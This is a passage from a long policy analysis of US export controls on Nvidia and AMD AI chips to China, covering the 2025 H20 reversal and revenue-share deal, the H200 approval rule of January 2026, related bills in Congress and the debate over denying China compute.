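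By the tests derived from the Strategy, the April ban did well on relative power, at considerable cost to Nvidia. Its effect on custody is less clear, because it reduced the number of chips in a country where American officials can't easily inspect them but also gave Chinese buyers another reason to turn to smugglers.

### The July announcement and the August licenses

Nvidia was the first to announce the reversal publicly, writing on its blog late on July 14 that it was applying to sell the H20 again. Fierce Network's *Nvidia resumes H20 chip sales in China, announces new GPU* quotes Nvidia's statement that the government "has assured Nvidia that licenses will be granted". Huang had met Trump in Washington that month and was in Beijing when the news came out, where he repeated it on Chinese state television.

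For more than three weeks, Nvidia had an assurance but no license. The government began to review applications in late July. According to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research organization, Huang and Trump agreed on August 6 that Nvidia would pay 15 percent of its H20 revenue, and the Commerce Department approved the licenses two days later. Lowenkron and Sasso (2025), citing an unnamed source, reported the arrangement for Bloomberg on August 10 and wrote that AMD would pay the same share of its MI308 revenue.

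Trump confirmed it at a press conference the next day. He said he had asked Huang for 20 percent and told him, "If I'm going to do that, I want you to pay us something." They settled on 15 percent. By his account, the payment was a condition of his approval, which matters for the legal arguments about it.

### How the payment was supposed to work

The government would get 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20s sold in China under the licenses. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA, AMD to Hand Over 15% of China AI Revenue*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Nvidia and AMD would get licenses only if they agreed to the payment, and that the administration had not decided how to use the money.

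The government published no regulation that defined the revenue, set a payment date or named an account to receive the money. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in late August that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had published no requirement. Six months later, Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) used almost the same words, but put the expectation at "15% or more". AMD's annual report also described the 15 percent as an expectation.

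Nvidia had clear reasons to agree. It had already written off much of its H20 stock, so keeping 85 percent of the revenue from those chips was far better than getting nothing. With gross margins above 70 percent, it could also have absorbed a small percentage charge on future production.

There is no public sign that the government collected anything. Neither Nvidia nor AMD mentions a payment in its annual report's discussion of the licenses. Nvidia had earned about $60 million from H20s under the licenses, so the government's 15 percent would have been $9 million. AMD reported selling about $390 million of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025, and 15 percent of that is $58.5 million. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, confirmed in early December that the company was prepared to pay if it shipped the chips, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent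 tax* (2025). Even if both companies paid in full, the total on these sales would be about $68 million. In August, one Wall Street research firm had expected $2 billion, the Tax Policy Center noted.

### The "American technology stack"

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the reversal on CNBC in July. He called the H20 only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said the aim was to sell China enough that its developers became "addicted" to the American technology stack. The "stack" is everything an AI application depends on, from chips to programming tools to models. Nvidia's programming tools, called CUDA, work only with its own chips. A company with years of CUDA software needs a lot of time and money to switch to Chinese chips, and while it stays with CUDA, its engineers improve the American tools.

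Nvidia made the same argument by comparing AI chips to 5G. In its statement on the payment, quoted in Windows Central's *NVIDIA and AMD will pay 15% for the right to sell* (2025), the company said, "America cannot repeat 5G and lose telecommunication leadership." The Chinese company Huawei had grown strong in its home market and then sold its mobile network equipment around the world. Huawei also makes China's leading AI chips. If Nvidia leaves the Chinese market, Huawei gets its customers, whose money and complaints about Huawei's software can help it build a better product and compete abroad. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, similarly argued that a ban on the H20 would hand Huawei the whole Chinese market.

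Nvidia claimed in its 2026 annual report that its exclusion from China had helped competitors build larger groups of developers and customers, which they could use to challenge it worldwide. The company has a large financial interest in this argument and gave no figures for it, but the mechanism is plausible, because Chinese engineers who have to use Huawei's tools will find and fix many of the tools' faults.

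Feith answered that China had come to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and telecommunications even though the United States had never placed comparable controls on them. The Chinese government wants self-reliance in any case, so chip sales would not make it give up on Huawei. The telecommunications example is particularly awkward for Nvidia because Huawei built its lead in 5G while it could still buy American chips freely, before Washington restricted it in 2019.

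He also objected to measuring success by Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. The stack includes cloud services, models and applications, and Chinese companies compete with American ones in all of these. A Chinese developer that uses Nvidia's chips to train a better model may strengthen CUDA while taking customers from OpenAI or Google. Whether the United States gains overall depends on which layer matters more. For the Strategy's purposes, models probably matter more, because they could give a country a decisive military advantage.

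The two sides also disagree about whether Huawei is limited by demand or by production capacity. If demand is the limit, each H20 sold in China may replace a Huawei chip and leave China's total compute about the same. Feith believes the limit is production capacity, in which case Huawei sells every good chip it can make and each H20 adds to the total. The administration's description of the H20 as weak doesn't resolve this disagreement. The H20 could keep Chinese developers away from Huawei only if it was better for their work than what Huawei could offer, which would also make it valuable to China.

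The April ban weakened the argument that sales would keep China dependent on US chips. Buyers come to depend on a supplier when they expect it to keep delivering. Chinese companies had just seen Washington stop sales of a product with no grace period, so a careful buyer would have started moving its software to other chips even after the licenses came.

### Trade talks and the price of a control

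The third reason was trade. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restriction a bargaining chip that the United States had used in its negotiations with China that spring. Lutnick tied the reversal to an agreement that China would resume exporting rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. The trade may have been sensible, since carmakers were running short of magnets and the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip. But it's hard to reconcile with what officials told Nvidia in April, when they justified the restriction by the risk that H20s would be used in Chinese supercomputers and set no end date.

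In August, Bessent presented the revenue share as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China, according to Fortune. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a Commerce Department adviser under President Biden, said in a comment published by DW that, if the reports about the revenue share were accurate, the administration was "trading away national security protections for revenue for the Treasury".

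Jennifer Lind, an international relations expert at Dartmouth College, was more worried about future decisions. She told Fortune that "political whim and personalist politics" now determined what companies could sell, instead of careful calculation about Chinese military power, and that this was "ruinous" for export controls. Her point holds even if the H20 was harmless, because once China has seen the United States trade away one control, it has reason to ask for the next one in every negotiation. The Dutch and Japanese governments, which Washington had pressed to stop sales of chipmaking machines to China, could also ask why their companies should give up revenue when the US government was taking a share of Nvidia's.

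### The legal objections

Article I of the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Tax Policy Center concluded that the two companies would in effect be paying an export tax.

The Supreme Court has read this clause strictly. The government may charge exporters for a service, but the charge must roughly match the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Court unanimously struck down a 0.125 percent harbor charge on exports because it was based on the cargo's value rather than the exporter's use of the harbor. A charge of 15 percent of revenue is 120 times as high and has no evident connection to what it costs BIS to process an application.

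The second objection is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the legal basis for the chip rules, prohibits the government from charging a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of an export license application. Congress could repeal this prohibition but could not override the constitutional one.

The administration never published a full legal defense of the payments. Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, told reporters in August that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics. The Tax Policy Center inferred that the companies and the administration might call the payments voluntary, since a gift to the Treasury is neither a tax nor a fee. It doubted that this defense would succeed if the companies could not get licenses without agreeing to pay.

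A somewhat better defense against the statutory objection is that the companies would owe money on sales, not on applications, so a company that got a license and sold nothing would pay nothing. A court might accept that the law bans only charges for handling paperwork. But Trump has said he asked for the money as a condition of his approval, which makes it difficult to separate the payment from the consideration of the license and weakens the claim that the payment was voluntary even more.

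The companies that pay the government a share of their revenue have the clearest grounds to sue, but they need its approval for their next sale. Nvidia and AMD both warned investors that the request for this share could expose them to litigation. The administration also seems to have taken the legal problem seriously, since it later designed its 25 percent charge on the H200 as a tariff on imports.

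### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, nine days after Nvidia announced the reversal, the White House published its AI Action Plan. In Feith's summary, the plan called on the United States to deny advanced AI compute to foreign adversaries, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and press allies to adopt the same controls instead of filling the gap with their own sales. Its language on denying compute was more explicit than anything in the Strategy, even though the administration was about to license AI chips for China.

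The plan set no performance threshold for "advanced" chips, which leaves room to defend both the plan and the resumption of H20 sales. Officials maintained that the H20 was a less advanced chip, and its arithmetic speed is far below that of Nvidia's best products. But the government had restricted the H20 in April because of its bandwidth, which was the same in July. The administration mostly argued that the chip was old, rather than that it had overestimated the danger or that the danger was worth accepting for the sake of trade.

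The plan also recommended that the government explore using location verification features in advanced chips to make sure that the chips were not in countries of concern. This resembles the firmware checks in the Strategy, but the plan's purpose was narrower. Such a check exposes a chip that was sold to Malaysia and has turned up in China. When the government has licensed a sale to China, however, confirming that the chip is in China doesn't show whether it is still in the buyer's data center. The Strategy's record of each chip and its owner would help to establish that.

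The plan also promoted the American technology stack, but as an export to allies and partners, while adversaries would be denied the compute. Lutnick and Nvidia applied the same argument to sales to China. The H20 licenses departed from the administration's own plan, at least in spirit, within about two weeks. That departure is better evidence on whether the chip sales abandoned an earlier line of reasoning than a comparison with the Strategy, which did not address whether China should be able to buy chips.

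### Beijing's response

On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "back door", a hidden function that would let outsiders track the chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied that it did. In its 2026 annual report, the company attributed the suspicion to bills in the US Congress that would have required certain features in its chips, and said that China's public questions had discouraged customers from buying.

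This is a difficulty for compute security. An American official would see a chip that shuts down in the wrong place as a safeguard that makes a sale acceptable, but the Chinese government sees it as a chip that foreigners can switch off. The proposal alone caused trouble, even though the bills had not passed and the H20, according to Nvidia, had no such feature. The Strategy hoped that China would come to safeguard its own chips, but China would probably have to control the safeguards too.

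Lutnick's remark about addiction seems to have made matters worse. The Financial Times reported in August that Chinese officials had found it insulting and had moved to limit purchases of the H20. At the end of that month, Nvidia told investors that some customers had licenses but that it had shipped nothing. It thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in October if "geopolitical issues" were resolved, but it left those sales out of its forecast.

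On September 15, Chinese antitrust regulators published a preliminary finding against Nvidia over its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, which China had approved with conditions. The regulators found that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products. US export controls required Nvidia to degrade those products, so the finding faulted the company for complying with American law. A Chinese agency had also endorsed efficiency standards for chips in new and renovated data centers, and Nvidia feared the government could use them to keep its products out. Nvidia also said the government was encouraging customers to buy from Chinese competitors.

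Nvidia sold $60 million of H20s under the August licenses, less than it had sold on an average day in early 2025. At $12,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, compared with the 1.5 million that ChinaTalk estimates China had bought up to April. AMD sold $390 million of chips. China's public warnings had been about the H20, which may explain part of the difference. AMD's sales suggest that Beijing's resistance to American chips was not total.

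Almost no H20s went to China for the rest of 2025, at first because of Washington and later mostly because of Beijing, so the reversal had little effect on relative power. Supporters of denial were lucky, since the administration had been ready to approve sales worth billions of dollars. Beijing's role also counts against the addiction argument, which assumed that Chinese developers would be free to choose the chips they liked best.

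### What the payment did for security

Deborah Elms of the Hinrich Foundation, a trade research group, said in TechRadar's *15 percent of Nvidia and AMD China chip sales*, "You either have a national security problem or you don't." A payment does not change the chip's speed or its buyer. It also gives officials no new information about where the chip is, so it does not help with custody either.

A charge could work as a mild form of denial by making chips more expensive. To keep its income per chip unchanged, Nvidia would have had to raise its price by 17.6 percent (1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.176). A Chinese company short of compute would probably pay that. The buyers most likely to be deterred are those who were already close to choosing Huawei, and the administration said it wanted to keep those buyers. If Nvidia absorbed the charge instead, China's costs would not change.

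BIS had a budget of roughly $190 million a year, so $2 billion could have paid for many more of the enforcement officers that the Strategy recommends. But BIS can spend money that goes to the Treasury only if Congress appropriates it, and the administration announced no plan to ask for that. The actual sales would have brought in about a third of BIS's annual budget.

The revenue share may have this benefit, but it also changes the government's incentives. The government earns more from every additional chip sold and every more expensive model it approves, whereas under an ordinary license officials gain nothing when an exporter sells more. The Tax Policy Center warned that the government could start making policy for the benefit of its business partners, and that companies might use political influence to get exceptions. The temptation is negligible with $9 million from Nvidia, but it would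 be much greater with a stronger chip that Chinese companies wanted to buy in large numbers. Nvidia was already asking for permission to sell them Blackwell chips.

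## The H200 approval of December 2025 and its conditions

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, the strongest chip of the previous generation, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The permission did not extend to Blackwell chips. The government attached many more published conditions to these sales than to the H20 licenses of August. Most of them apply before a chip leaves the United States, and none requires anyone to check where the chip is afterward.

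### The announcement

Trump wrote on social media that he had informed China's leader, Xi Jinping, of the decision and that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to "approved customers", Fortune (2025) reported. He excluded Blackwell chips and their planned successor, Rubin. According to DW, the Commerce Department was still working out the details, and the same approach would apply to AMD and Intel.

Trump did not say how many chips could be sold or set out specific conditions. Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* reports that he wrote the charge as "$25 per cent" and that a White House official confirmed he meant 25 percent. Officials regarded the decision as a compromise between selling China Blackwell chips and selling it no American chips.

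Trump also complained that the Biden administration had made American companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted, according to The National (2025). But ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had bought about 1.5 million H20s. Still, the complaint reflects a real change in method, because China would now get an older version of what American companies used instead of a chip that Nvidia had weakened for it.

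The day before, the Institute for Progress had warned that Chinese labs could use H200s to build AI supercomputers that perform about as well as the best American ones, though at higher cost, according to a news story carried by the radio station WDEZ.

### What the January rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, without a public comment period. The rule moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS still presumes denial for applications that lack any of the required certifications, and it can reject an application even if it includes them all.

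A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at 15,824 and 4,800, is well under both limits. BIS probably chose the ceiling to fit AMD's MI325X, which it names alongside the H200. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, based on AMD's listed speed. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits. Unlike the 2023 thresholds, this ceiling also limits memory bandwidth, though the limit is generous.

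The rule also caps exports of each chip model to China and Macau at half of what US customers have received for domestic use, measured in total TPP since the model's launch. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, puts the limit at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. That many H200s would supply about four times as much arithmetic as the 1.5 million H20s, but only 72 percent as much memory bandwidth. The new policy could therefore add far more to China's training capacity than the H20 had, and somewhat less to its capacity for the lightest kind of inference.

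The cap compares sales of the same model, not China's total compute with America's. American companies were already moving to Blackwell, which the cap leaves out. The cap does discourage Nvidia from designing another chip just for China, since a chip with no American sales would have a cap of zero.

Two further conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any US order for its advanced chips, and that the chips for China won't take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US customers. Nvidia could easily certify this for H200s already in stock, but it would be harder for newly made ones because TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell chips with closely related processes.

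The remaining conditions concern the buyer and the product:

- The chips must not serve military or military-intelligence purposes, or nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Barred parties may not use them remotely either.
- The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers and how it secures its site.
- The exporter must list the intended cloud customers that are in China or seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, or that have their headquarters or ultimate parent there.
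- An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications before each shipment leaves. It may test a sample.

The January rule's bar on military use relies on BIS's own definitions of military users and its own lists of barred companies, so the Defense Department's "Chinese Military Company" label does not disqualify a buyer. Khawam notes that Tencent, a likely buyer, has that label.

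Much of this depends on what the exporter says about the buyer, and the exporter relies on what the buyer says about its customers. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications but doesn't commit to a particular method. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that the certifications face "significant verification challenges", partly because a buyer can redirect chips once they are in China. The exporter risks penalties for a false certification, so Nvidia has a reason to ask questions, but a Chinese customer has much less reason to answer them truthfully.

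### Why the chips go through the United States

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the cheapest route to a Chinese data center would not normally include the United States. But the January rule eases review only for exports from the United States. Shipments of the same chips to China from other countries remain under a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The laboratory test must also take place in the United States.

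Testing in the United States has a security purpose, since American officials can supervise the laboratory and check that the chips match those in the application. Routing the chips through the country also lets the government collect its 25 percent. On January 14, the day before the BIS rule took effect, Trump ordered a tariff on a narrow set of advanced chips that enter the country but aren't intended for use there, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. It applies to chips of the same performance class, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Additional Tariff Imposed on Imports of Some Semiconductors* lists exempt uses, including US data centers and repairs, so the tariff applies to H200s bound for China but not to those bound for American data centers.

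Importers can often get duty refunded when they re-export goods. EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) reports that the government allows no such refund for this tariff. With refunds, the tariff would have raised almost nothing from sales to China. Companies can also usually avoid duty by keeping goods in a foreign trade zone, which counts as outside US customs territory, and exporting them from there. BIS made that harder, perhaps on purpose, by requiring the test to take place within the customs territory.

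The tariff avoids the two main legal objections to the 15 percent share, at least in form. It taxes imports rather than exports, and importers owe it whether or not they have applied for a license. Unlike the August arrangement, it also has a rate set in an official document and an agency that knows how to collect it.

A court might still look at the tariff's substance. The chips enter the United States because BIS would otherwise presume to deny their sale to China, and the duty applies to chips bound for China but not to those for American data centers. A challenger could argue that this is an export tax collected a few days before the chips are exported. The tariff was also imposed under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which is for imports that threaten national security, yet BIS effectively requires these imports. Khawam reports that critics have questioned the tariff's legality.

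The tariff is also lighter than a 25 percent share of revenue would have been. Nvidia would have had to raise its price by a third to keep its income per chip unchanged under the revenue share, but only by a quarter under a 25 percent tariff on the full price before duty. The increase could be smaller still, because the duty depends on the value declared at import, which may be lower than what the Chinese customer pays.

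### An application from a Chinese cloud company

Suppose a Chinese cloud company wants 20,000 H200s for a data center in Guizhou, in southwestern China, and Nvidia applies for the license. Under the same assumptions as before (10²⁶ operations at 40 percent of listed speed), that cluster could train a large model in about five months.

If the company wanted the chips for its data center in Malaysia, the presumption of denial would apply, because its headquarters are in China. BIS was presumably trying to stop Chinese companies from building up compute abroad. But the result is odd from the standpoint of compute security, since American officials would probably find it easier to inspect a building in Malaysia than one in Guizhou.

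Nvidia submits the chip's specifications and its US sales figures. A server maker that applied instead would need to get these figures from Nvidia. Khawam's estimate implies US shipments equal to about 1.8 million H200s, so an order for 20,000 would use about 2 percent of the cap. Nvidia then certifies that the order will not make any US customer wait longer.

The hardest part of the rule concerns the cloud company's customers. If the cloud company plans to rent the chips to a carmaker, a game studio and a university, Nvidia has to get their names and pass them to BIS, along with a description of how the cloud company screens new customers. If one of the university's laboratories designs missiles for the Chinese military, the cloud company must not let it use the chips. A cloud provider could have thousands of customers and sign up more every day, and the rule has no schedule for updating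 the list.

Nvidia must also verify that the cloud company and its customers won't transfer the weights of models the customers train to any user the license doesn't disclose, unless BIS agrees. If the carmaker trains a driving model, it may need BIS's permission to give it to a parts supplier. Read literally, the condition would also prevent a customer from publishing its weights for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do. BIS would have trouble enforcing this, because nothing in a set of weights reliably shows which chips trained it.

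Suppose BIS approves the license after the usual review. Nvidia flies the chips from Taiwan to the United States and pays the tariff. The duty on 20,000 chips declared at $30,000 each is $150 million. That is more than twice what the 15 percent share could have raised from the sales Nvidia and AMD reported under it in 2025. The laboratory picks a sample, measures the chips' speeds and memory, and certifies that the results are no higher than the application states. Nvidia sends the certificate to BIS and ships the chips to Guizhou.

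From then on, the cloud company may not pass the chips to another Chinese firm without a new license, and applications for that license face a presumption of denial. But if it quietly moved 2,000 of them to a military institute, no procedure in the rule would alert BIS. Neither Nvidia nor the buyer has to report periodically which chips are still there.

### The conditions beside compute security

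The table compares what the published BIS rule required of every applicant with the measures the Strategy proposed for tracking chips. BIS can add conditions to an individual license, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" detailed terms.

| Measure in the Strategy | Nearest condition in the January rule | On paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| License that identifies chips, recipient and planned transfers | Application with chips, buyer and remote users; new license for any transfer within China | Present |
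| Keeping chips from rogue actors | Bar on military and weapons users, including remote ones; customer screening by the buyer | Partial: directed mainly at China's military |
| Record of each chip's resale and relocation | No reporting after delivery | Absent |
| Proof that owners have decommissioned old or broken chips | None | Absent |
| Officials' visits to compare chips with the inventory | BIS may confirm certifications by methods of its choice | Partial: no promised visits |
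| Tamper-evident cameras between visits | Description of the buyer's physical security | Absent |
| Location checks through firmware | None | Absent |
| Shutdown in the wrong place, operating permissions, locks on training | None | Absent |
| Fines, criminal charges, loss of future shipments | Ordinary export-control penalties | Present, though mostly a threat to the exporter |
| No equivalent | Performance ceiling, 50 percent cap, priority for US supply, laboratory test, limits on sharing trained weights | Additional |

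The rule is weakest after delivery, the stage the Strategy's system relies on most. The additional conditions mostly serve other aims. The performance ceiling and the cap limit how much China gains relative to the United States, and the supply conditions protect American customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not require location verification, though the laboratory would have been a natural place to check for it. BIS announced in its press release that the testing would verify each product's "performance and security", but the specifications that the rule lists for the laboratory are arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity, none of which is a security feature.

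The omission is surprising because the administration's own AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location features six months earlier. Beijing's suspicions about the H20 may explain it, since a mandatory tracking function might have prevented any H200 trade. A firmware check would also have had limited value inside China, because it could reveal that chips had moved from Guizhou to Beijing but probably not that they had moved within a city.

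### The bills in Congress

Members of both parties had tried to put conditions on such sales before Trump approved the H200. The stand-alone version of the GAIN AI Act, U.S. Congress' *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025), would require companies that want to export advanced AI chips to a country of concern to certify that US buyers have priority. Its sponsors included the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer.

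The Senate passed the proposal in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. BIS's supply conditions still do roughly what the act would have done, and Banks's office later said that the H200 rule had incorporated the act's core principles. The act was not a strong form of compute denial, since it would have let China buy whatever chips Americans didn't want.

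Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the more ambitious AI OVERWATCH Act ten days after Trump's announcement. The procedure in the original text, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), comes from the law on arms sales. The Commerce Department would have to send Congress each proposed license for an advanced chip 30 days before approving it, and Congress could block the sale by joint resolution. The committee approved a revised version 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, shared and described as "Correct" a post that called the bill an attack on the president's authority.

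The notice would probably matter more than the power to block a sale. A president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale. Khawam counts about 300 attempts to stop arms sales this way, none successful. But with notice, the committees would learn the buyer, the quantity and the conditions while they could still object.

Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced their version, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), in April. It would have stopped the H200 trade at least temporarily by ending all existing licenses for such chips and requiring BIS to refuse new ones until the administration had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. After that, each license would have needed a certification that it didn't harm the US advantage in total installed processing power. It's hard to see how an official could honestly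 certify that for a large H200 sale, unless the American chips merely replaced Chinese ones.

The April text would also ban outright the sale of any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more. BIS had drawn the same line in January, so even the sponsors had come to treat the H200 differently from Blackwell. To prevent more chips designed to fit the rules, the ban would also cover any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that exceeds the 2023 thresholds. A new chip with the H20's arithmetic speed would escape the ban, but it would need a license and notice to Congress because of its memory bandwidth.

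By July the bill had moved closer to the administration's position. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) says the version in the Senate's annual defense bill "codifies" Trump's restrictions. That version would bar the most advanced chips for 18 months and require certifications to Congress before sales of weaker ones. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its own defense bill on July 22 while the Senate's was stalled.

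The act is not yet law, but it now has a good chance. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put it and two related bills into the final defense package. One of the related bills, the Chip Security Act, deals with tracking chips after export. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Both chambers still have to pass the package, and Trump has to sign it. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The compromise seems to fit that view, since it bans Blackwell-class chips and leaves the H200 subject to licenses and a 30-day notice.

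A ban on Blackwell sales would change little at first, because Trump was already refusing to allow them. But it would prevent him from offering Blackwell in a trade negotiation, the way the administration had used the H20 restriction in 2025.

### How far this went beyond the H20 reversal

The government could allow sales of the H20 and still defend its performance thresholds, because the chip was just below them. The H200 far exceeds those thresholds, so to approve its sale the administration had to change its policy on chips above them. It raised the threshold for a presumption of denial on exports to China from a TPP of 4,800 to 21,000.

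The government gave little explanation for this. It had justified the H20 restriction by citing the risk that China would use the chips in supercomputers. Going by Nvidia's listed speeds, about 1,500 H200s are enough to build one, a third of the number of H20s needed. BIS did not explain in the January rule why this risk had become acceptable for the stronger chip. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said only that controls should evolve with technology and that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

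The H200 policy was better on custody than the August licenses, for which the government had published no comparable conditions. But it was a much bigger concession on relative power, because the H200 is much faster than the chips licensed in August and the cap allowed hundreds of thousands of them.

The approval compares more favorably with the first Biden rules, because it would have left China further behind the best available chip. The H800, legal to sell to China until October 2023, matched the best American chip of its day in AI arithmetic. By the time Trump approved the H200, Nvidia's American customers were buying the B200, which is 2.3 times as fast. An administration could reasonably decide to keep China one generation behind, a weaker form of compute denial, and raise the threshold as American chips improve. But BIS did not adopt that principle. It set a ceiling that fits two existing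 products and left open whether Blackwell will qualify once Rubin has replaced it.

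## The dispute in early 2026 over whether denial makes sense

The H200 approval reopened the question of whether the United States should withhold advanced chips from China at all, which Washington had treated as settled since 2022. Former Biden officials and the head of a leading AI company called the sale a serious mistake. In February 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, replied that looser controls may be right if superintelligence is not imminent. Much of the dispute depended on how fast AI was improving, and there is now far more evidence about that.

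### The case for denial

Supporters of compute denial rarely set out their whole argument, but it has four premises:

1. Compute drives capability. A country with more compute can train better models and run more copies of them.
2. China cannot soon replace American chips, because it cannot make enough good ones itself.
3. A delay would matter. Keeping China's AI months or years behind is worth more to the United States than the sales it gives up.
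4. Superintelligence may be near, so even a short delay could decide which country gets it first.

The argument still has some force without the last premise. The United States might want to slow China's military use of AI by a year or two even if superintelligence were decades away. But it would then have to weigh that delay against the lost sales, whereas almost any commercial cost looks small next to losing a race to superintelligence.

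Chinese developers are well placed to judge whether a lack of compute holds them back, and some say it does. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, then a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, who in May 2025 called limited chips and computing resources "the most severe problem". DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint. Even Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary against stricter controls, says Chinese models lag because the controls caused a shortage of compute.

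*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire, provides the most detailed evidence that China cannot replace American chips. McGuire worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). He compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published product plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Even assuming that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026, twice his median estimate, he calculated that it would produce only about 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. His figure for 2027 was 2 percent. The comparison leaves out China's other chipmakers, but also AMD and Google, so the ratio between the two countries is probably not very different.

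A small share of Nvidia's output could still be enough to train a competitive model, but McGuire argues that the amount a developer needs keeps growing, because the compute used in a leading training run has risen 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 H200s that could finish one year's leading training run in 29 days would need about 17 months for the leading run two years later. McGuire therefore expected the controls to have more effect over time. In a 2026 podcast with his colleague Sebastian Mallaby, CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he said this was why the strong model DeepSeek released in early 2025 had not surprised him.

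McGuire estimated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would get more compute than its own factories could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Khawam estimated that the rule BIS issued a month later allowed less than a third of that number. But according to CFR's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, even one million H200s would raise the compute China installed in 2026 by 250 percent over relying on Chinese chips alone. Khawam's figures imply an increase of about 220 percent. CFR concluded that the United States should sell China no AI chips.

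Some conservatives agreed with the Biden officials. In testimony published by the conservative think tank American Compass, Oren Cass called the administration's stated policy of denying compute to adversaries "exactly correct" and complained that it had "inexplicably reversed course". Rush Doshi, who had worked on China at the National Security Council, thought selling American hardware to a country with so many engineers and so much electricity was "possibly decisive in the AI race". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which quotes Doshi, also saw a sharp break in US strategy but thought the importance of the break would depend on what the administration did next.

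### Amodei's nuclear comparison

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called the sale "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reports. Despite the nuclear comparison, his argument was closer to McGuire's. He said that the United States was many years ahead in making chips and that the heads of Chinese AI companies themselves blamed the embargo for holding them back, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over 'crazy' decision to sell advanced* (2026).

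Six days later Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, called it a must-read, more for its remedies than its warnings. One remedy was to block sales of chips and chipmaking tools, which Amodei thought was perhaps the most important single action available. He also thought that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. Unlike McGuire, he therefore relied on all four premises, and the short timeline explains much of his alarm.

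The nuclear comparison is weaker than the argument behind it because it likens China to a rogue state, a category from which Hendrycks expressly excluded China. Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers and needs the same scarce chips, so it gains commercially from denial, much as Nvidia gains from sales, but these interests don't make either of them wrong.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

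Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The New York Times that the H200 decision was "nuts". The article he wrote with Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government, is more cautious. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, Foreign Affairs, 2026) argues that most positions on AI policy depend on unstated guesses about whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether a country that falls behind can easily catch up, and whether China is racing for the most advanced AI or waiting to copy it.

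Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds. Sullivan and Feldman discuss chip controls most directly in the four where China is racing:

| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
| --- | --- | --- |
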